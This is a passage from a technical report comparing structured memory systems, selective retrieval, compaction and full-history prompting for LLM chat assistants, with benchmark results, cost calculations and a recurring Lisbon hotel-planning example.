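Yu and colleagues trained the small model, which has 4 billion parameters, on part of LongMemEval and tested it on 100 other questions. The answering model got 85 percent right with the small model's selections, which averaged 213 tokens, and 75 percent right when it received the 50 messages directly, about 14,600 tokens. When a model with 32 billion parameters and no special training made the selections, it chose about 1,000 tokens and the score reached 93 percent. On LoCoMo the gain almost disappeared, with 68 percent for the small model and 67 percent for a plain search for the 20 best messages.

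The shortening step can still lose information. Human reviewers traced 13 of the small model's 15 errors on LongMemEval to this step, and most of these were on questions that combine several sessions. The small model kept the right messages but left out details that seemed minor within one message and mattered in combination. On LoCoMo, the search missed the evidence in 24 of 60 errors, and the answering model made the mistake in another 24.

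The Lisbon conversation has 22 messages before the final question, few enough for the search to return them all, so the hotel list and both budgets would reach the small model unchanged. But with windows of eight messages that overlap by one, the last window would cover exchanges 8 to 11, which are all about Porto. A model that reads only this window and a question about Lisbon might well drop the remark about stairs as irrelevant. A single window for the whole conversation would avoid this, but it would also give the small model a longer input, which the windows are meant to prevent.

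The user also has to wait for this work. In Yu and colleagues' setup, LazyMem took 41 seconds on average to answer a question, which is too slow for an ordinary chat. NanoMemory, an earlier system that also processes messages only when asked, took 55 seconds.

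## Does structured memory beat sending everything?

Premise 4 is that software can record how a conversation is organised and select from that record without losing what matters. To test this, researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once with the full history and once with what a memory system selects. Most use the LongMemEval and LoCoMo benchmarks. The results differ widely, partly because many come from companies that sell memory systems.

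### The two main benchmarks

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests five abilities with 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Each question has its own history of about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens. Human experts wrote the facts that each answer needs. A model playing the user then revealed them indirectly in chat sessions, for example by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The researchers edited these sessions by hand and placed them among unrelated chats.

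| Ability | Questions | What the assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | 150 | Recall something from one session, including its own replies |
| Multi-session reasoning | 121 | Combine statements from two or more sessions |
| Knowledge updates | 72 | Use the current fact after the user has changed it |
| Temporal reasoning | 127 | Work out dates, order and intervals |
| Abstention | 30 | Recognise that the user never gave the information |

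*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of ten long two-person conversations and 1,986 questions. Of these questions, 841 need one fact, 282 combine several, 321 concern time and 96 need outside knowledge as well as the conversation. The other 446 are trick questions that the assistant should refuse to answer, and many studies leave them out and use only the remaining 1,540. Published figures for the average conversation length range from about 9,000 to 26,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues object that LoCoMo has no questions about an assistant's replies or about facts that a user has updated.

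Both benchmarks fit in a modern context window, so penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, considers the standard version of LongMemEval more a test of context windows than of memory. But researchers can compare a memory system with full history only if the benchmark fits in the window.

### Wrong answer keys and rival scores

The penfieldlabs audit found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4 percent. Yu and colleagues found 19 wrong reference answers among the 314 questions they used to test LazyMem, a similar rate. In an example from *Locomo-Plus* (2026), the reference answer places an event on a Sunday, but the dialogue places it on a Saturday. Two human graders marked a model's correct answer wrong, while the AI judge checked the dialogue and accepted it.

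Most studies use an AI judge, because a correct answer can take many forms. Wu and colleagues' judge agreed with human experts more than 97 percent of the time, and the one in *EvalMem* (2026) agreed on 96.7 percent of 120 answers. A weaker judge in *A-TMA* (2026), an open Llama model, matched a human on only 72 percent of 50 LoCoMo answers when it could also mark them partly correct. The penfieldlabs audit also found that LoCoMo's judge accepted up to 63 percent of deliberately wrong answers. High agreement on ordinary answers doesn't rule this out, because few of them are written to fool a judge. A gap of two or three points between systems on LoCoMo therefore means little, but a gap of thirty is hard to explain by judge error.

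Mem0 and Zep have disputed each other's LoCoMo scores since 2025. Chhikara and colleagues, who presented Mem0, reported 66.9 percent for their system and 72.9 percent for sending the full history. Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that its service scored 75.14 percent, after correcting an error in its first calculation. According to *LoCoMo*, a page by the competing project Hebb Mind, Mem0 answered that Zep had set up Mem0's software incorrectly.

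Both companies now report much higher scores. Mem0 reports 91.6 percent for April 2026, but Hebb Mind could not reproduce that score with Mem0's public test code. Zep claims 94.7 percent in *Agent memory built for production*, and Mem0's *AI memory benchmarks* lists a claim of 96.1 percent from ZeroMemory, a third system. If 6.4 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a strict judge would give a system that answered every question correctly only about 93.6 percent. Scores above that suggest that the judge is lenient or that the system repeats some of the errors in the answer key.

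These rankings also tend to omit the most useful comparison, which is with sending the full history. *ContextFact* (2026) compares its design with ten other memory systems and also tests full history, but leaves that result out of the ranking. The top memory system in such a ranking may therefore still do worse than sending everything.

### A fact store against the full history

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, March 2026) compared structured memory with sending the whole conversation. The researchers, who work at Bricks Technology, used Mem0's open-source software for the memory condition. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, extracted facts from each conversation, the software retrieved the 20 most similar to each question, and GPT-5-mini, a larger model, answered from them. In the other condition, GPT-5-mini or the open model gpt-oss-120b received the whole conversation.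 GPT-5-mini also judged every answer three times, and the majority verdict counted.

Besides LoCoMo and LongMemEval, they used PersonaMem v2, which tests whether an assistant's answers stay consistent with a user's habits and preferences. Its conversations average 23,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model read | LongMemEval | LoCoMo | PersonaMem v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
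| GPT-5-mini with the full history | 82.40 | 92.85 | 69.75 |
| GPT-5-mini with Mem0 facts | 49.00 | 57.68 | 62.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b with the full history | 48.20 | 81.69 | 60.50 |

With the same model reading, full history scored 35 points higher than the Mem0 facts on LoCoMo and 33 points higher on LongMemEval. The gap was only 7 points on PersonaMem v2, probably because lasting preferences are easy to write down as short facts. Scores also depend heavily on which model reads the history. In the last row, gpt-oss-120b got less than half of the LongMemEval answers right although it had the full history. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit did not give that model the Mem0 facts, so the results don't show whether selection would have helped it.

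The extraction shrank each LongMemEval history by a factor of about 35. Three examples show what it lost.

| Question | What Mem0 retrieved | Answer from Mem0 | Answer from full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many days passed between visits to two New York museums? | The user likes art-themed day trips | 0 days | 7 days |
| What was the user's previous occupation? | The user managed interns at a startup | Managed interns | Marketing specialist |
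| How often does the user go to yoga? | Twice a week | Twice a week | Three times a week |

In the museum example, the extractor kept the user's interest but dropped the dates. In the second example, it kept an activity but not the job title. The store also still listed two yoga classes a week after the user had increased them to three.

The study tested one memory system with a cheap extractor, and Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit warn against applying the result to all memory systems. Mem0 itself reports more than 90 percent on LongMemEval, though with a different setup. The judge might favour answers from its own family of models, but GPT-5-mini wrote the answers in both of the most important conditions. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit recommend memory for long-running assistants and call the loss of accuracy modest, which is true on PersonaMem v2 but not on the other two benchmarks.

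### How many questions before memory is cheaper

To find the break-even point, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculate the cost of *N* questions about one finished conversation as follows.

Full history: *F* + (*N* − 1) × *c*

Memory: *W* + *N* × *r*

*F* is the cost of the first question, when nothing is in the cache, and *c* is the cost of each later question, with a 90 percent discount on the cached history. *W* is the one-time cost of extracting the facts, and *r* is the cost of answering one question from them. For a history of 101,601 tokens, the average on LongMemEval by their count, *F* is $0.0265, *c* is $0.0036, *W* is $0.0437 and *r* is $0.0013. The costs are equal when

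*N* = (*W* − *F* + *c*) / (*c* − *r*) = 0.0208 / 0.0023 ≈ 9

Memory is therefore cheaper from the tenth question, and by the twentieth it costs $0.0700, compared with $0.0947 for resending the full history. The break-even point is 13 questions for a history of 30,000 tokens and 9 for both 200,000 and 500,000. This number levels off because a longer history costs more both to extract from and to resend.

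The result depends heavily on the cache discount. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used only a 90 percent discount, so the calculations below apply their model to two others. The discount on the history saves $0.0229 per question (*F* − *c*), so the history costs 0.0229 / 0.9 = $0.0254 at full price. The remaining $0.0011 of *F* covers the question and the answer.

- **A discount of 97.5 percent**, as on Claude Fable 5.2. A later question costs 0.0254 × 0.025 + 0.0011 = $0.0017. The break-even point is (0.0437 − 0.0265 + 0.0017) / (0.0017 − 0.0013) ≈ 47, or roughly 50 questions. The divisor is so small that rounding moves the answer by several questions.
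- **No cache hits.** Every question costs $0.0265, and the break-even point is 0.0437 / (0.0265 − 0.0013) ≈ 1.7. Memory is cheaper from the second question.

With a cache that lasts minutes, someone who asks one question a day is in the second situation, while someone who asks fifty in an afternoon is in the first.

The price of the answering model matters too. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 answers the questions and GPT-5-nano still extracts the facts. Reading the 101,601 tokens from the cache costs 2.0 cents per question, while reading the 1,046 tokens of facts that Mem0 retrieved on average costs 0.8 cents at the full input price. The 1.2 cents saved per question cover the cost of extraction after four questions, even if the cache never expires. With this model, sending selected facts saves money if they take up less than one fortieth of the history, and here they take up about a hundredth.

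The fact store's lower cost has to be weighed against its lower accuracy. At LongMemEval's accuracy rates, 20 questions would yield about 10 correct answers from the fact store and 16 from full history. With the 90 percent discount, each correct answer would cost 0.71 cents from the fact store and 0.57 cents from full history. The fact store becomes cheaper per correct answer only after about 37 questions, and this comparison assumes that wrong answers do no harm.

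### When selecting beats sending everything

Other studies find that a model does as well or better with selected text. *DYCP* (Choi, Zhang and Choi, Emory University, 2026) presents a method that selects raw exchanges without any extra calls to a language model.

1. The software computes an embedding of each exchange once and stores it.
2. When a new message arrives, the software scores every earlier exchange by its similarity to the message. It puts the scores on a common scale, where 0 is the average for the conversation, and subtracts 0.6. Only clearly relevant exchanges keep a positive score.
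3. It finds the run of consecutive exchanges with the highest total and keeps it. It then looks for the next best run, and stops when the totals become too low.
4. It sends the chosen runs to the model in their original order.

Because a run is selected by its total, a weak exchange between two strong ones stays in. In the Lisbon conversation, the remark about stairs comes between two exchanges about Porto hotels, so a run covering both exchanges would include it.

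Choi and colleagues tested the method on 500 LoCoMo questions. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 100.

| Model that read the history | Full history | DyCP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 | 80.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.2 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| Claude 4.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

DyCP sent about 5,000 tokens per question instead of 25,750. This raised the older models' scores by 5 to 9 points but barely changed those of the two newer ones. With full history, GPT-4o did much worse once a conversation passed 300 exchanges, or when the relevant text came early. GPT-4.1 did not get worse as conversations got longer. Selecting parts of the history therefore helped mostly by making up for a weakness that the next generation of models largely didn't have. It still cut GPT-4.1's wait before the first token from 2.4 seconds to 1.0, and raised Claude 4.0's scores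 by about 3 points on two other sets of conversations.

Choi and colleagues also explain why older studies favour memory systems. Several used models with windows of about 4,000 tokens, less than a third of a LoCoMo conversation, so any "full history" test would have had to cut most of it.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *MemMachine*. They work at MemVerge, which develops the system. MemMachine stores every message unchanged and indexes each sentence. When a message matches a question, the software also retrieves the message before it and the two after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

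| Benchmark | Model that read the history | Full history | MemMachine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | GPT-5-mini | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| EpBench (events in invented stories) | GPT-5-mini | 77.5 | 73.4 |
| EpBench | GPT-4o-mini | 50.1 | 71.4 |
| MRCR (one of several similar replies) | GPT-5.2 | 32.3 | 79.6 |

Full history slightly outperformed memory systems in Wang and colleagues' own LoCoMo test with GPT-5-mini, although they write that memory systems do better even on conversations that short. MemMachine's largest gain is on MRCR, but GPT-6 Astra now does that task almost perfectly without a memory system, so selecting which history to send would have little left to improve.

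MemMachine looks better on LongMemEval. GPT-5-mini answered 92.2 percent of the questions correctly from the 20 best matches, about 5,200 tokens per question, and 93.0 percent from the 100 best. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit measured 82.4 percent for the same model with full history. This suggests that good selection can add about 10 points at 100,000 tokens, but the two studies used different prompts and judges. Wang and colleagues also tried a dozen settings on the same 500 questions and did not report a full-history baseline there. These differences do not easily explain the gap between 93.0 percent for MemMachine, which keeps the original messages, and 49.0 percent for Mem0's facts.

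Gadzhiev and Kislov (2026), who work at the company that makes the system, report the best published result for extracted facts in *Synthius-Mem*. The system sorts facts about a person into six areas, such as work, preferences and social circle. They report that it scored 94.4 percent on LoCoMo, compared with 85.5 percent for full history. Their 1,813 questions include trick questions, of which the system handled 99.6 percent correctly. A store of known facts has an advantage on these because it contains nothing about topics the person never mentioned. Gadzhiev and Kislov also claim to exceed human performance, but the human figure of 87.9 is an F1 score, which measures overlap in wording, while theirs is the percentage of answers that a judge accepted.

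Hu and colleagues' topic tree, Context-Agent, also beat full history, though only on their own benchmark of fairly short conversations.

### Less text or better structure?

A memory system usually sends less text and also changes its form. Chroma's test with focused prompts showed that sending less text can help a great deal when someone already knows which text is relevant, but it did not involve any structure. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) separated the two effects by changing only what the software stored and keeping the search, the answering model (GPT-4o) and the judge the same. The raw excerpts were 512-character pieces of the transcript. The facts were typed records, such as decisions, events and personal attributes, written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the LoCoMo column covers only the 699 questions that involve time, several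 facts or outside knowledge.

| What GPT-4o received | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| Selected raw excerpts | 43.9 | 67.4 |
| Selected raw excerpts and extracted facts | 42.5 | 64.6 |
| Selected extracted facts, linked in a graph | 28.0 | 45.4 |
| Only the most recent messages | 5.0 | 11.8 |

Sending selected raw excerpts instead of the full history lowered the score by 16 points on LoCoMo but raised it by 7 on LongMemEval, where the history is at least four times as long. (The full-history score on LongMemEval comes from Wu and colleagues, who used a different judge.) Turning the text into facts lowered the score by another 16 points on LoCoMo and by 22 on LongMemEval. Linking the raw excerpts in a graph did not change the score, which was 43.1 percent on LoCoMo. Facts are shorter than excerpts, so An also tried sending four times as many facts, but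 this raised the score by only about 1 point.

The cause seems to be lost wording. In An's example, a user asks for type hints "everywhere" in a program. A summary saying only that the user prefers type hints leaves out the word that made the request a rule. When An deleted a random fifth of the text in every excerpt, accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 43.9 to 35.5 percent. Deleting four fifths lowered it to 9.0 percent.

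Extraction did beat raw excerpts in two situations. On invented conversations where every important fact matched one of the extractor's categories, 81 percent of the questions that combine several facts were answered correctly with extracted facts, and about 25 percent with raw excerpts. Using extracted facts also led to more refusals of LoCoMo's trick questions, 15.0 percent against 6.5, though both rates are poor. An's cost comparison agrees with the calculations for Mem0. Facts made each question about 40 percent cheaper, but a thousand correct answers cost only slightly less with facts ($11.90) than with excerpts ($12.50).

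Two tests of GPT-4o on the same benchmark gave opposite results. The model did better with selected text than with full history in Choi and colleagues' test, but 16 points worse in An's. An's test used only the harder questions and sent about 2,100 tokens of short excerpts, while Choi and colleagues' method, DyCP, sent more than twice as much, in whole exchanges. How the software cuts the raw text and how much it sends may therefore matter as much as whether it selects at all.

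Choi and colleagues also tested three systems that use a language model to divide, summarise or retrieve the conversation. With GPT-4o on LoCoMo, these scored between 43.4 and 67.2, below both full history (75.1) and DyCP (83.3). Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that only one of four text memories clearly beat plain search. HingeMem is an exception, as its event records scored 13 points higher than a plain text search in its designers' own test.

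Structure seems more useful as an index to the original messages than as a replacement for them. Wu and colleagues found that storing extracted facts instead of exchanges lowered accuracy overall, although it helped on questions that combine several sessions. Keeping the whole exchanges and using the facts only to find them raised accuracy by 5.4 percent. Attaching dates and narrowing the search to the relevant period helped the software find 6.8 to 11.3 percent more of the evidence for questions about time. An's results also suggest that dates help. The pipeline with raw excerpts, which gives the model the date of each session, answered 50.2 percent of LoCoMo's time questions, compared with 14.0 percent for a standard search of the same excerpts. On the other question types, the two differed by no more than about 4 points.

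### Histories that don't fit

None of these comparisons covers a history too long to send in full. LongMemEval has had a longer version since 2024, with 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens per question, but Wang and colleagues still leave testing on it to future work. BEAM, a newer benchmark accepted at ICLR 2026, tests ten memory abilities on histories of up to 10 million tokens. Another newer benchmark, LongMemEval-V2, extends the format to agents that use websites.

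Memory systems also do worse as histories grow. Mem0 reports that its own system scores 64.1 on BEAM at 1 million tokens and 48.6 at 10 million. A larger store contains more facts that resemble the answer, so the search is more likely to return the wrong ones. Gadzhiev and Kislov cite a finding that the accuracy of answers based on similarity search can fall from about 85 to 45 percent as a collection grows from 1,000 to 10,000 documents.

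## Could larger windows or the model itself do the job?

Memory systems get less accurate as histories grow. Someone who favours full history can take this as a reason to stop building these systems and send everything that fits while waiting for larger windows and better models.

### The case for larger windows

The weaknesses that structured memory is meant to fix have been shrinking fast. Anthropic's price for reading cached text fell fivefold between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and GPT-6 Astra almost always finds the right passage among a million tokens. Software that works around a weakness loses much of its value when the weakness goes. The DyCP selection method made GPT-4o more accurate but not GPT-4.1, so a developer who built it for GPT-4o would have kept only the savings in time and money after switching to GPT-4.1.

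Another part of the case doesn't depend on models improving. A fact store keeps only what was extracted before anyone asked the question. Mem0's extractor dropped the museum dates, so no later model can recover them from the store, but the full history still contains them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects longer contexts to work. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that extending them "isn't a research problem" but a matter of engineering and inference. He compared reading a million tokens to days of human learning. He thinks this kind of learning, combined with what a model knows from training, may be enough for most work.

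Patel had asked about a video editor who spends six months learning a host's tastes. Amodei answered that people who use Claude for coding seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel suggested that code is a special case, because a codebase already serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, since the model learns what it needs by reading the codebase into its context. But the example also gives some support for structured history, because programmers have already sorted the code into files and named functions.

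Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much context such learning would need. A person's reading and verbal thinking at work come to about 100,000 tokens a day, or roughly 35 million a year. Screenshots use far more tokens. At two screenshots a second, a million tokens cover half an hour of computer work, and 10 billion cover eight months. Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing 30-fold a year and thought that even a fraction of that pace would soon make very long contexts practical.

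### Replies

Patel replied that windows grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed in roughly the same range, and that people notice models getting worse on much longer inputs. Amodei said models can get worse this way when a company trains them on short contexts and then serves them at long ones. Since then, accuracy at a million tokens has risen steeply, but the leading windows have stayed near a million, which partly supports both men.

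Cost is one obstacle to larger windows. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, Epoch AI's 35 million tokens would cost $350 to write to the cache and $7 for each question that reads them back. After any pause of more than five minutes, writing them again would cost another $350. If the model needed as much memory per token as Llama 3 70B, the KV cache would fill more than 140 H100 chips. Amodei names storing this cache as the difficulty, and Epoch AI notes that Google held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost.

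Some histories are also far too large for any current window. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence*, a paper on personalising Gemini, says that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed a million tokens "by orders of magnitude". Google therefore selects what the model reads, which it calls context packing.

A large window also helps only if the application uses it. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reported complaints about Google's chat application. One user estimated that it remembered only about 16,000 tokens of conversation, or 25 to 30 messages, despite the advertised million. Other users said that Google's AI Studio offered the full window. These reports are anecdotal, and Google had not responded when the article appeared.

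In June 2025, Breunig's publisher raised the concern that the handbook he is editing on context engineering would become obsolete. He replied that clear and consistent instructions will stay hard to write however good the models get, because people still misunderstand each other. That is a good reason to write instructions carefully but a weaker reason to build topic trees, since a colleague who heard the whole conversation seldom needs it filed by topic.

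The objection to selecting early applies only to software that discards the original transcript. Software that stores the whole transcript and sends the model part of it can retrieve the rest later. The open question is who chooses that part, and when.

### Letting the model manage the history

Developers can let the model delete, summarise, take notes or search instead of resending everything or designing a structure in advance. The leading assistants and coding agents already work this way.

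| Method | What the model reads | Who decides | Explicit structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing tool results | The history without old search results and files | The developer, by a fixed rule | None |
| Notes in files | Notes that the model reopens when it needs them | The model | Whatever the model writes |
| Compaction | A summary, often with the latest exchanges in full | The developer sets the time, the model writes the summary | Headings at most |
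| Recursive language model | Results of code that it runs on the stored text | The model, after it has the question | Temporary, for one question |
| Memory across chats | Selected facts from other chats | The model, with corrections by the user | Topics and projects |
| Branching or restarting | A copy up to a chosen message, or a new text | The user | A tree or separate chats |

Clearing tool results is the simplest method. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the company's servers by default remove the oldest results when a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. They keep the latest three and leave a placeholder in place of each one removed. The developer's own copy of the history stays complete. Because each removal breaks the prompt cache, the developer can set a minimum amount to clear at a time.

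Before the removal, the model can receive a warning and copy anything important into note files to reopen later. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that clearing alone improved performance on its internal search tasks by 29 percent, and clearing combined with notes by 39 percent. In a 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84 percent and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overflowed the window. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on internal tasks. In LOCA-bench, deleting old results changed accuracy by less than 3 points.

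A model can usually run a search again, so deleting the result does little harm. But another search won't recover a user's deleted remark that their partner can't climb stairs, and an ordinary chat consists mostly of such remarks.

### Compaction

Compaction shortens the user's remarks as well as the tool results. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the developer's program can request a summary at any time, or the server can write one when the input passes a size the developer has set. With the first method, summarization can run in the background while the conversation continues, and the latest exchanges can be kept word for word.

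OpenAI also compacts at a size the developer sets, but it returns the summary in an encrypted form "not intended to be human-interpretable", so the developer can't check whether the summary kept the hotel prices. Some tools compact only when the window is nearly full. Docker's agent software compacts at 90 percent of the window by default (*Managing Context & Compaction*), as does the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool (*Compaction*).

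Garrit (2026) argues in *Don't trust large context windows* that automatic compaction comes too late. In this programmer's experience, models get worse from about 100,000 tokens whatever the size of their context window, so a model that is already performing badly writes the summary. Current models can probably handle simple lookup beyond that point, but the argument applies wherever their decline begins.

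Anthropic publishes the default instructions for compaction that runs in the developer's own program. They list five parts to include: the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps, and other context to preserve, such as the user's preferences and any promises made to them. In Anthropic's example, compaction shrinks a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000.

These headings suit a task that moves steadily forward. If the software had compacted the Lisbon conversation after exchange 11, the current state would have been a search for a hotel in Porto. Whether the summary kept the Baixa hotel at €940 would have depended on whether the model expected the user to return to Lisbon. Anthropic says compaction is less suitable for tasks that need precise recall of early details.

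### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) objects that compaction relies on the assumption that some early details can safely be forgotten. Its method keeps the text unchanged outside the prompt and lets the model query it with code.

1. The software stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only a description of it, such as its length and opening words.
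2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, search it or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can call a language model on each piece and save the answers in new variables. A loop can make many such calls.
4. The model sees only a short extract of what the code prints, so its own context stays small.
5. When the model stores its answer in a variable called Final, the software returns it.

With recursion depth limited to 1, the code can call ordinary language models, while a higher limit lets the models it calls open Python sessions of their own.

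Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about software projects. Answering a BrowseComp-Plus question requires facts from several of 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line of a 131,000-token text and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare nearly all pairs of entries in a 32,000-token text. Scores run from 0 to 100.

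| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the text in its prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The first row has a zero only because the documents did not fit in GPT-5's window. On those documents, compaction scored more than 20 points below the methods that kept the original text. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, wrote the summaries, so better summaries might lose less. The two OOLONG texts fit in the window, so the software probably had nothing to compact, which would explain why the first two rows barely differ on them.

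The coding agent did about as well as the recursive model on the first three tasks, so most of the gain on those tasks came from keeping the text outside the prompt. Recursion made a large difference only on the pairs task, where a larger window would not have helped because GPT-5 failed on an input that filled about an eighth of its window.

The method has weaknesses. On OOLONG, a question cost $0.43 on average at depth 1 and $0.14 with a direct prompt. The typical run was cheaper than a direct prompt, but a few runs in which the model struggled raised the average. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, which often made syntax errors, going from depth 0 to depth 3 lowered the CodeQA score from 66 to 44. None of the four tasks is a conversation, and in a chat the user would have to wait while the model wrote and ran its code.

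The model chooses what to read after seeing the question, which answers the objection to early selection, but it still has to search well. In a long version of the Lisbon conversation, code that searched for "hotel" would find the remark about stairs because the user mentioned the Porto hotel in the same message, while a search for "Lisbon" would miss it.

The conversation is still stored as a flat transcript, and any structure exists only in the variables the model creates to answer one question. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes this working state as "an unstructured REPL buffer" (a REPL is an interactive programming session).

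*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes all these methods with one notation. If *x* is everything written so far, the model reads Π(*x*), where Π is a rule for selecting context. Keeping the full history means Π(*x*) = *x*, while sliding windows, retrieval and compaction use other rules. In the paper's recursive version, the model sees only the subproblem it is working on and passes the answer back to the problem above. This works like Grosz and Sidner's focus stack, where a subtopic comes off the stack once it closes.

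The recursive model still benefited from human advice. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent on its own, 50.6 percent as a recursive model, and 65.6 percent as a recursive model with the researchers' hints on how to break the problems down. On the mathematics problems, the recursive model without hints solved only 5.6 percent, while plain GPT-5.2 solved 26.0 percent.

### Training a model to remember

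Models can also learn to manage long texts through training. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively on unrelated tasks. Its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28 percent, and it ran more than three times as fast. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MRCR, a test that uses artificial conversations, by rewarding correct answers on 64,000-token inputs with two similar replies. The skill carried over to 1-million-token inputs with eight similar replies.

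LazyMem's small selection model was also trained on chat histories, but a larger model with no special training selected better. Training may therefore be most useful for reducing the compute that selection needs.

Other researchers want the model itself to change as it learns. The fixed-size summary in a linear attention layer is a simple form of learned memory. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the founders of the start-up Engram describe models that are "always training". One of them, Jessy Lin, says that models are limited more by their understanding of new and changing contexts than by raw intelligence. Amodei thinks there is a good chance that a single model will learn on the job within a year or two. Epoch AI suggests that a learned KV cache could hold experience that a text summary would lose.

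This kind of memory has no explicit structure that a person can read. If a model stored the Lisbon budget in its weights, the user could not open a list and correct €800 to €1,000.

### Memory across chats

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information from one chat to another, and in each the model does most of the choosing.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, saved a list of facts, mostly when the user asked it to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, these notes missed a lot and went out of date. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers. A new version from June 2026 can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over.

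Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own test results. Between 2025 and 2026, scores rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent for recalling facts, from 55.3 to 71.3 percent for following preferences, and from 52.2 to 75.1 percent for accuracy over time. These figures compare generations of OpenAI's system, so they do not show how it would perform against a model given all the past chats.

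According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches the user's history only when context is likely to help, and it does not keep every detail. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may be incomplete. The button "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source. To remove a saved fact completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and anything else that contains it.

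Claude saves memories during the chat and sorts them into topics that the user can open and edit (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). This is the most explicit structure of the three. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats when the user asks. By default it does not save sensitive matters such as health, so the remark about stairs might not carry over to a later chat.

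Google's Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on past chats, Google Photos, YouTube history and other services. The model determines whether any of this could help with an answer.

### When a memory turns up in the wrong place

Automatic memory can let facts from one part of a user's life affect answers about another. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course, who Gemini may infer loves golf when they are only there for their son. MediaPost reports that Google calls this over-reliance "tunnel vision", and that a user's fondness for coffee shops might shape a plan for a trip to Australia.

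In one OpenAI example, a user at home in California asks for takeaway food that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore because of an outdated memory that the user is there. Even OpenAI's example of a good answer carries some risk. Asked to plan free days after a work trip, ChatGPT steers the user away from Singapore's food halls on the first night because of a saved memory that they dislike cramped seating when alone, but the user has not said whether anyone is coming along this time.

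These examples come from the companies themselves, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The problem is also hard for users to notice. Breunig calls one form of it context confusion, in which the model makes assumptions about the user that affect its answers in ways people don't fully understand. OpenAI lists sources under some personalised answers but warns that the list may not show every factor.

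To avoid such errors, software would have to record what each fact applies to. In the Lisbon conversation, the need for a lift applies to both cities, but the €700 budget applies only to Porto.

Projects, which group related chats, are a rough way to mark this. Anthropic gives Claude a separate memory for each project so that unrelated or confidential details don't mix. But the separation may not be complete. According to another version of Anthropic's help page, Claude also uses memory from chats outside the project, and can use project memory elsewhere, unless the user turns this off. ChatGPT has a project-only setting that stops memory from passing in either direction.

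### Branching and starting again

Users can also organise the history themselves. They can open a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude, neither of which adds to memory. In Gemini they can switch off Personal Intelligence for one chat, but Google notes that the model can still use earlier parts of that chat.

Starting a new chat is a common way to get rid of old mistakes. Epoch AI observes that models can get stuck on their earlier errors until users feel they have to start over. Garrit writes a specification by hand and opens a new session with it, so that a person decides what matters next. This works well for a programmer with a clear task, but most people will not make the effort to write a specification to book a hotel.

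Some applications let the user branch a chat, which creates a second conversation from an earlier message. The user in the Lisbon conversation could have branched after the first exchange and planned Porto there. The Lisbon chat would then have contained no Porto prices or budget, and the user could have returned to it without explaining the switch. But the user mentioned the stairs while planning Porto, so unless they repeated this in the Lisbon chat, the assistant could have recommended the hotel in Alfama, which has no lift.
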